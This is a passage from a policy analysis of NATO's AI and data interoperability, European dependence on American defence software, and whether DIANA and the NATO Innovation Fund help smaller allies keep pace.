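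In January 2026, NATO kept 2030 as its date for fully enabling multi-domain operations and added a longer vision for 2035. It also made some standards compulsory for national digital systems used by forces that serve under NATO's top commander or are due to contribute to the alliance's defence plans. Other parts of the strategy are only advice to governments until they join a network for a NATO-led operation. Soare wanted this kind of coordination, but a government that ignores the advice for years may discover in a crisis that its systems cannot connect.

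The allies were less specific at their Ankara summit that July. They wrote in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* that they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". ECFR describes this as a pledge to make both interoperable, but the declaration uses "interoperable" only for the cloud. It gives no deadline for either and does not say who will build the cloud. Soare's forecast is therefore still plausible for national forces, while NATO's headquarters have a better chance of being ready by 2030.

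### What if two allies' AI systems disagree?

In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer who directs NATO's intelligence policy, gave the example of two allies that each train an AI model on their own satellite images, with their own labels and priorities (Breaking Defense, *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*). Each ally sends a NATO commander an intelligence report, and the reports contradict each other, a problem that better data connections would not solve.

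One model might identify a vehicle as a missile launcher with 90% confidence, while the other identifies it as a fuel truck with 80%. The commander cannot simply trust the higher number, because the percentages are not comparable if the first ally tested its model on clear summer images and the second on images taken through cloud. Lynch wants allies to agree on how to train and document models, how to show which model produced a report, and how much confidence a commander needs before acting on it.

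Lynch said that progress depends mainly on governance, "not necessarily" on more capability, and that the next three years would determine whether NATO sets standards before the technology outpaces them. Soare had already called for common rules on data and on metadata, which describes where data came from and how people may use it. Lynch's example shows that allies also need rules for the conclusions that AI draws from the data. These rules may be harder to agree on, because explaining how a model works can reveal what a country's intelligence services know.

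### Would interoperability make Europe more dependent on America?

ECFR objects that the quickest way to make systems compatible may be to adopt American software, which would leave Washington in control of how allies operate and upgrade their forces. It cites the Government Reference Architecture, American software intended to let drones from different manufacturers work together. The US Air Force manages the updates, and European manufacturers told ECFR they cannot see substantial parts of the code, although the US describes it as open source. American export rules also cover some of it.

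Those rules have already limited how an ally's weapons can be used. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow/SCALP cruise missiles, but Ukraine could not at first use them against targets inside Russia. The mission-planning software and data fell under American export rules, so Washington had to approve such strikes.

David answers that NATO has "full sovereignty" over its version of Maven because it owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls software updates. A Palantir employee told AFCEA that the alliance owns the software too. Maven can also run AI models from different suppliers, including the French company Mistral. This largely answers the fear that Palantir could take NATO's data, but it does not show that NATO could maintain and improve the system for long if Palantir stopped supplying engineers and new code, or if Washington told it to stop.

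Soare had expected sovereignty to become an issue. She wrote in 2023 that less than 1% of cloud providers in Europe were European, but gave no source. Governments are now looking for alternatives. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for Palantir's products to be replaced within two years, and the French army has tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise. France and Germany agreed to examine a shared European system with Arcadia as a starting point, according to TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*.

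These plans could produce the fragmentation that Soare warned about. German officials fear that Arcadia would simply replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, and they want to protect Germany's own plans for a data platform, according to TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. Europe could end up with separate American, French and German systems. The German notes accept, however, that whatever Berlin builds must be able to exchange information with Arcadia.

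That suggests a solution, because allies can be interoperable without using the same product. Once they agree how their systems exchange data, each can choose its own supplier. NATO says it wants to reduce its dependence on single vendors. It has awarded contracts for a new air command system to the American companies Anduril and Palantir and the French company Athea, and will evaluate their competing versions, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*. ECFR would go further and give every participating government access to the source code, with an independent multinational body to manage it. It concedes that if Washington refused, building a separate European architecture would be expensive.

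### Could AI translate between different systems?

Marco Criscuolo, a senior NATO official for digital policy, has suggested that AI might make uniform standards less important. NATO has about 2,000 standards. According to *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, Criscuolo said that in the long term AI could translate between different countries' standards, so the alliance would spend less on the standards themselves and more on "mediation services". If he is right, allies could keep many of their old systems, and Soare's case for common data formats would weaken.

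NATO is already trying a simple version. In *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, Gustave, the chief data officer at NATO's operational headquarters, describes AI tools that help to tidy "unclean" data from all 32 allies. The tools can convert gallons to litres, recognise that two differently spelled names refer to the same unit, and find tanks that have been counted twice. They are meant to give the commander an accurate list of the forces available for a plan, which analysts now take too long to produce.

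Such tools can also make mistakes that look like good data. If two battalions have similar names, a program might merge them and report only one. Gustave's slides describe using past patterns to estimate missing values. That may be good enough for planning fuel supplies, but a commander about to send a unit into combat needs to know whether its readiness figure was reported or estimated.

Translation can make it cheaper to connect old systems, which would help allies that cannot afford to replace them. It cannot recover the radar echoes that Link 16 discards, give one ally permission to use another's intelligence, or determine which of two conflicting reports is right. Allies would still have to decide what data to share and on what terms.

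## Can DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund keep smaller allies from falling behind?

In June 2021, before DIANA or the NATO Innovation Fund existed, Soare proposed ways to keep new technology from dividing the allies. She argued in *Innovation as Adaptation* that innovation should drive NATO's adaptation. In practice, governments first agreed how the alliance should change, in policy cycles that could last a decade, and then looked for technology to suit. Soare wanted trials of new technology to shape the plans. If an exercise showed that cheap drones could find and destroy tanks, for example, NATO would revise its plans for tank units without waiting for the next scheduled review.

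She made five proposals:

- NATO would set up a civil-military capability for assessing technology. It would draw on armed forces, companies and universities to follow new developments, including those in China and Russia, and would monitor transfers of critical technology to countries outside the alliance.
- NATO would give priority to combinations of technologies, such as AI with autonomy, and ask which mix offered the most lasting military advantage.
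- NATO would set benchmarks tied to military results, and judge innovation by measurable improvements in forces, deterrence and resilience.
- Allies would innovate together so that none fell behind, and would make it easier to transfer technology to one another.
- NATO and the EU would create a joint task force with renewable two-year mandates. By then they had consulted each other on their plans for EDTs only twice.

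Soare named the United States, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands as leaders that already had national approaches to adopting emerging and disruptive technologies. She wrote that military use of these technologies was mainly a long-term prospect for most allies in Central and Eastern Europe.

### What did Soare fear about the accelerator?

In February 2021 Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, proposed a Defence Innovation Initiative. It met political obstacles, and in June the allies agreed on an accelerator instead. Soare described the accelerator as "opt-in, and off-budget", meaning that each government could choose whether to join and those that did would provide extra money themselves.

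Soare thought the accelerator might help NATO keep its technological edge, but questioned whether it would build enough capacity among smaller and more vulnerable allies. If wealthy governments joined and poorer ones stayed out, companies in the wealthy countries would gain money, military contacts and places to test their products. The existing gap would then grow, and could produce a "two-speed, two-tier alliance". Soare treated this as a risk that good rules could reduce, because the allies had not yet decided how the accelerator would work. She was writing about a plan, before NATO set up the two bodies, so her warning does not judge the bodies themselves.

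### How does DIANA choose and support companies?

DIANA is part of NATO, and its employees are NATO staff. According to the International Board of Auditors for NATO's *Summary Note for Council* (2025), its mandate is to speed up technology with civilian and military uses while drawing on resources that allies and NATO bodies already have. NATO DIANA (2025) counted 16 accelerator sites, where companies receive training and advice, and more than 200 test centres across the 32 allies. Soare's term "opt-in" therefore fits the separate NATO Innovation Fund much better than it fits DIANA.

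Each year DIANA publishes a list of military problems, which it calls challenges, and invites companies to propose solutions. In June 2026, it announced six, including human survivability and the autonomy of uncrewed systems (NATO DIANA, 2026). The companies it selects will start a six-month programme in January 2027.

Science|Business' *Innovators hope Nato's Diana scheme will open doors* reported that a company in the 2026 programme received €100,000 for those six months and a place at one of the accelerator sites. It could also use the test centres. A company that makes delivery drones, for example, might learn there that jamming cuts off the drones' radio, and hear from soldiers that they cannot change the battery while wearing gloves. DIANA takes no shares in return for its grants.

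Companies that attract strong military interest can move on to a further stage, called Mission Track since 2026. Few companies get that far, according to figures in NATO DIANA (2025) and NATO DIANA (2026).

| | 2025 programme | 2026 programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals received | More than 2,600 | More than 3,600 |
| Companies selected | 72 | 150 |
| Companies that advanced to the further stage | 14 | 15 |
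| Countries where those companies are based | 10 | 10 |
| Further grant for each company | €300,000 | €300,000 |

DIANA doubled its intake but moved only slightly more companies to the next stage, so a company's chance of advancing fell from about one in five to one in ten.

The 150 companies came from 24 countries, so eight allies had none. Small allies can do well. The first five companies on Mission Track were Estonia's Spacedrip, two American firms, one British and one Norwegian, according to Defense Daily's *NATO Accelerator Program Includes Two U.S. Firms For Prototyping, Potential Adoption*. But counting countries can make the programme look more evenly spread than it is, because a country with one company counts as much as one with 20. There are only 16 accelerator sites, so at least half the allies do not host one.

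The sums are also modest. If every company received the standard grants, the 2026 programme paid out €19.5 million, or about €800,000 for each country represented. That is enough to keep a start-up going while it tests a prototype, but not to build a national technology industry. A company from a small country may gain more from the introductions to foreign armed forces than from the grant.

Soare had also suggested inviting like-minded partners from outside the alliance into the accelerator. NATO (2026) announced that DIANA and Ukraine had signed a memorandum in October 2026 on developing and testing technology together. This cooperation falls short of membership, but it could give companies from allies of any size access to a country with recent experience of fighting a large war.

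### Who pays for the NATO Innovation Fund?

The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund that buys shares in young companies and aims to make a profit. NATO launched it in 2022 but does not invest in it or take part in its decisions, according to the fund's *Connect with us*. The money comes from the governments that chose to join.

Companies apply to the fund by sending a presentation or getting an introduction, not through an annual competition. Its initial investments range from €3 million to €15 million, according to the NATO Innovation Fund's *The only fund built for the Alliance*. That is 30 to 150 times DIANA's first grant. In return, the fund takes part ownership of the company and is usually involved in its board. The fund runs for 15 years because the technologies it backs can take seven to ten years to develop.

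The NATO Innovation Fund also applies NATO's principles of responsible use when it chooses investments, according to its *Statement on principal adverse impacts of investment decisions on sustainability factors* (2026). As an investor, it can refuse money to a company that ignores them, whereas the Data and AI Review Board can only advise national forces.

Canada became the fund's 25th member, and its first from North America, on 21 November 2026, according to *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (Canada's Department of National Defence, 2026). Its commitment of €64.6 million took the total past €1.1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*). Tucker (2026), in *Canada joins NATO innovation fund, promises ‘business as usual’ with US*, interprets the decision as a reaction to dwindling cooperation from the Trump administration. That may help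 explain the timing, but Canada had said since 2023 that it intended to join.

Seven allies remain outside the NATO Innovation Fund: the United States, France, Albania, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovenia. The United States and France have large defence industries and many private investors. The other five are small and have more to lose by staying out, because the fund invests directly only in companies headquartered in participating countries. Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia also lack a finished national AI strategy.

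The NATO Innovation Fund's voluntary membership comes closest to what Soare warned about, because it has left out some of the countries with the least capacity. But membership does not simply follow wealth, since Bulgaria, Romania and all three Baltic states have joined and the United States, the richest ally, has not.

### Where does the fund invest?

Membership in the NATO Innovation Fund does not guarantee that a country's companies will receive investment. The fund's *Backing the capabilities that secure our future* listed 24 companies in October 2026. The fund's descriptions and two investor profiles on the European technology news site Tech.eu, *NATO Innovation Fund (NIF)* and *NATO Innovation Fund*, together give the home countries of 20. Eleven are British and three are German. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain and Sweden have one each.

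None of the 20 comes from Central and Eastern Europe east of Germany, where Soare thought militaries were furthest from using new technology. If the other four all did, the region would still make up only a sixth of the portfolio.

The fund's two aims, earning competitive financial returns and building capacity across its member countries, help to explain this. Investors who seek returns tend to go where there are already strong universities, experienced founders and other investors. A Romanian company may need the fund's money more than a British one and still look like a worse investment. The fund's leaders were aware of the problem. Hommels and Murray (2025), in *Time to Supercharge Europe’s Innovation Ecosystem*, urged investors to look beyond Britain and Germany, "from Poland to Portugal".

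The fund also reaches other regions indirectly, by investing in smaller venture funds. In 2024, it presented its first such investments partly as help for regions where start-ups were short of capital. Verdict named Southern and Eastern Europe and the Nordic countries as areas of focus. The NATO Innovation Fund now lists nine of these funds, including OTB Ventures, from Central Europe, and BSV Ventures, which supports companies from the Baltic states. It also has a team in Poland to speed up adoption in the region.

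A Baltic start-up may therefore receive some of the fund's money without appearing in the list of 24. It is hard to tell how much difference this makes, because the fund could use company data from only one of the nine in its sustainability statement for 2025. The investments are also likely to be small. Twin Track Ventures, another of the nine, typically invests between £150,000 and £500,000, compared with at least €3 million when the fund invests directly.

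### Have armed forces bought the products?

A company can raise money, hire engineers and find civilian customers without any armed force using its product. 2D Photonics, one of the fund's companies, received a €211 million grant in 2026 to make data connections for AI computing faster and more energy-efficient. The grant is a success for the company and probably for European industry, but it has not yet left any army better equipped.

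Adoption is harder to measure. NATO DIANA (2026) reported in January that allies had adopted the technology of more than 25 companies or tested it in operational environments. A company would count whether a navy borrowed one of its sensors for a week's exercise or bought 100. The NATO Innovation Fund's *Twenty-four NATO Allies. One mission* reports more than 100 "adoption campaigns", in which the fund puts its companies in touch with defence ministries and other buyers. A campaign may end without a sale, so neither figure shows how many products armed forces have bought.

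The fund's best example is Tekever, a Portuguese maker of surveillance drones that several allies have adopted. Its aircraft had flown 10,000 hours in Ukraine by July 2025 and have now flown more than 50,000 hours on operations. Uplift360, which recovers high-value composite materials, has a contract with Luxembourg's defence directorate. The Royal Navy has tested a quantum sensor from Aquark, though this does not show that it will buy one.

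These examples are progress, but they fall short of the benchmarks Soare proposed in 2021. Her approach would require NATO to measure what changed in the armed forces, such as how much sooner an Estonian brigade detects drones after buying a new sensor, and not just count the companies supported.

John Ridge, the NATO Innovation Fund's chief adoption officer, warned that investment alone does not automatically strengthen defence (NATO Innovation Fund, 2026). He wanted defence ministries to make it easier for start-ups to compete for contracts. European start-ups in defence, security and resilience raised a record $8.7 billion in 2025, up from $5.2 billion the year before. Private investors put far more into these companies in that one year than the fund has to invest over its whole life, so a lack of money for start-ups is probably not the main obstacle in Europe as a whole.

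### How does a product get from a start-up to an army?

DIANA tries to help with its Rapid Adoption Service. An ally describes what it needs, and DIANA looks for a suitable company among those it has supported. DIANA can then award a contract on the ally's behalf for a study or a trial. If the trial goes well, the ally can decide whether to buy the product in quantity.

In December 2025, NATO DIANA (2025) described a contract of this kind for the British Ministry of Defence, which wanted to find and test a new technology. The following April, NATO DIANA (2026) announced the service's first research and development contract for an ally. Under it, Canada's defence research agency hired the British company HonuWorx to do an engineering study. Canada can use the study to decide whether the technology meets its needs, but has not yet bought any equipment.

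Britain and Canada are wealthy allies with their own research agencies. A small defence ministry with few technical specialists could gain more from the service because it would not have to search dozens of foreign companies itself, though it would still need the money to buy any technology it chose.

The allies adopted the Rapid Adoption Action Plan at The Hague in June 2025 to shorten this last stage. Hommels and Murray, who were then chair and vice-chair of the NATO Innovation Fund, explained how it should meet its target of 24 months:

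- New products should go through their first tests within a year. Companies would use "innovation ranges" for this, and NATO would award badges to products that had been through testing.
- NATO would continue to pilot Task Force X, a form of contract that lets start-ups demonstrate products with units already deployed on operations.
- Allies would share their market research, so that one country could evaluate a product faster after another had tested or adopted it.
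- NATO would tell companies more clearly what its defence plans require, and give them a single "front door" to information about contracts.

Shared research could help smaller allies most. If Norway had tested an underwater robot for six months, Bulgaria could start from the Norwegian results and test only for conditions that differ in the Black Sea. This would save money and might lead both navies to buy compatible equipment. But Bulgaria would still have to trust the Norwegian tests, follow its own procurement rules and fund the purchase. In 2023, Soare found the longest delays in national procurement.

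Hommels and Murray were optimistic about the plan, though their fund stood to gain if governments bought from start-ups more quickly. They still accepted that the plan's success would depend on whether each government changed how it buys.

The fund's leaders and private-sector representatives met the North Atlantic Council on 4 November 2026 to discuss how to strengthen defence innovation (NATO, 2026). The Brussels Times' *NATO’s €1 billion venture fund seeks cutting-edge tech for defence dominance* (2026) reports that Fiona Murray, by then the fund's chair, and Ari Jónsson, its president, briefed the allies. The head of the rocket company Isar Aerospace and a co-founder of the investment fund Expeditions also spoke. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, praised the fund for connecting the allies' ambitions with entrepreneurs and capital. The article mentions no new money or purchasing commitments,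 so the meeting is better evidence of political support than of faster adoption.

### Does the EU fill the gaps?

Soare hoped that closer cooperation between NATO and the EU would bring more money and less duplication. She complained in 2021 that both organisations were creating more and more defence innovation bodies, which made it hard to coordinate work even within one organisation.

The EU now has its own accelerator for start-ups whose technology has military uses. In July 2026 it chose 20 companies from 499 applicants, and none was Romanian, according to *Circa 500 de startupuri au intrat în competiția UE pentru apărare* (Grosereanu, 2026). A Romanian start-up can apply to both DIANA and the EU accelerator, which gives it a second chance, but both choose the strongest applicants and so may help the same regions twice.

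The joint task force that Soare proposed could help address this. DIANA and the EU could, for example, accept each other's test results so that a small company would not have to test the same drone twice. They could also compare their lists of winners, see which countries are missing from both, and offer training there before the next round.

### Can smaller allies specialise without becoming dependent?

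Soare's advice to smaller allies seems to conflict with her earlier work. In 2020 she associated specialisation with dependence on the leading allies, but in 2021 she recommended it, supported by technology transfers, as a way to prevent new gaps. She pointed to cyber as a field where smaller allies had already specialised, although she mentioned that NATO had had trouble integrating cyber capabilities into its operations.

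The transfers only partly reconcile the two positions, because they can narrow the technology gap and still leave smaller allies dependent. Suppose Latvia specialises in detecting drones by sound, and the United States gives it a program that recognises vehicles in satellite images. Latvia gains a tool it lacked, but if it receives only the finished program, Washington can withhold updates, and Latvian analysts may be unable to find out why the program makes mistakes. Latvia would be much less dependent if the transfer included the source code, the training data and courses for its own specialists.

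Specialisation can also make allies depend on each other, as Estonia's influence in cyber suggests. Portugal's Tekever shows that a company from outside the largest allies can supply several others in NATO with equipment they want. Not all the work has stayed in Portugal, though, because Tekever opened its second factory in Britain.

Specialisation does not suit every task. An ally with excellent underwater robots would still have to rely on other countries' AI in a crisis on land. Every ally therefore needs at least a few people who can check another country's AI and question its output, which costs far less than building a full set of systems.

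DIANA and the fund are not designed to arrange transfers of this kind. They help companies develop products that other allies can buy, and a buyer does not automatically get the source code or the right to change it. Governments would have to negotiate those terms separately, and Soare noted in 2021 that some of the allies with the most knowledge were unwilling to share it.
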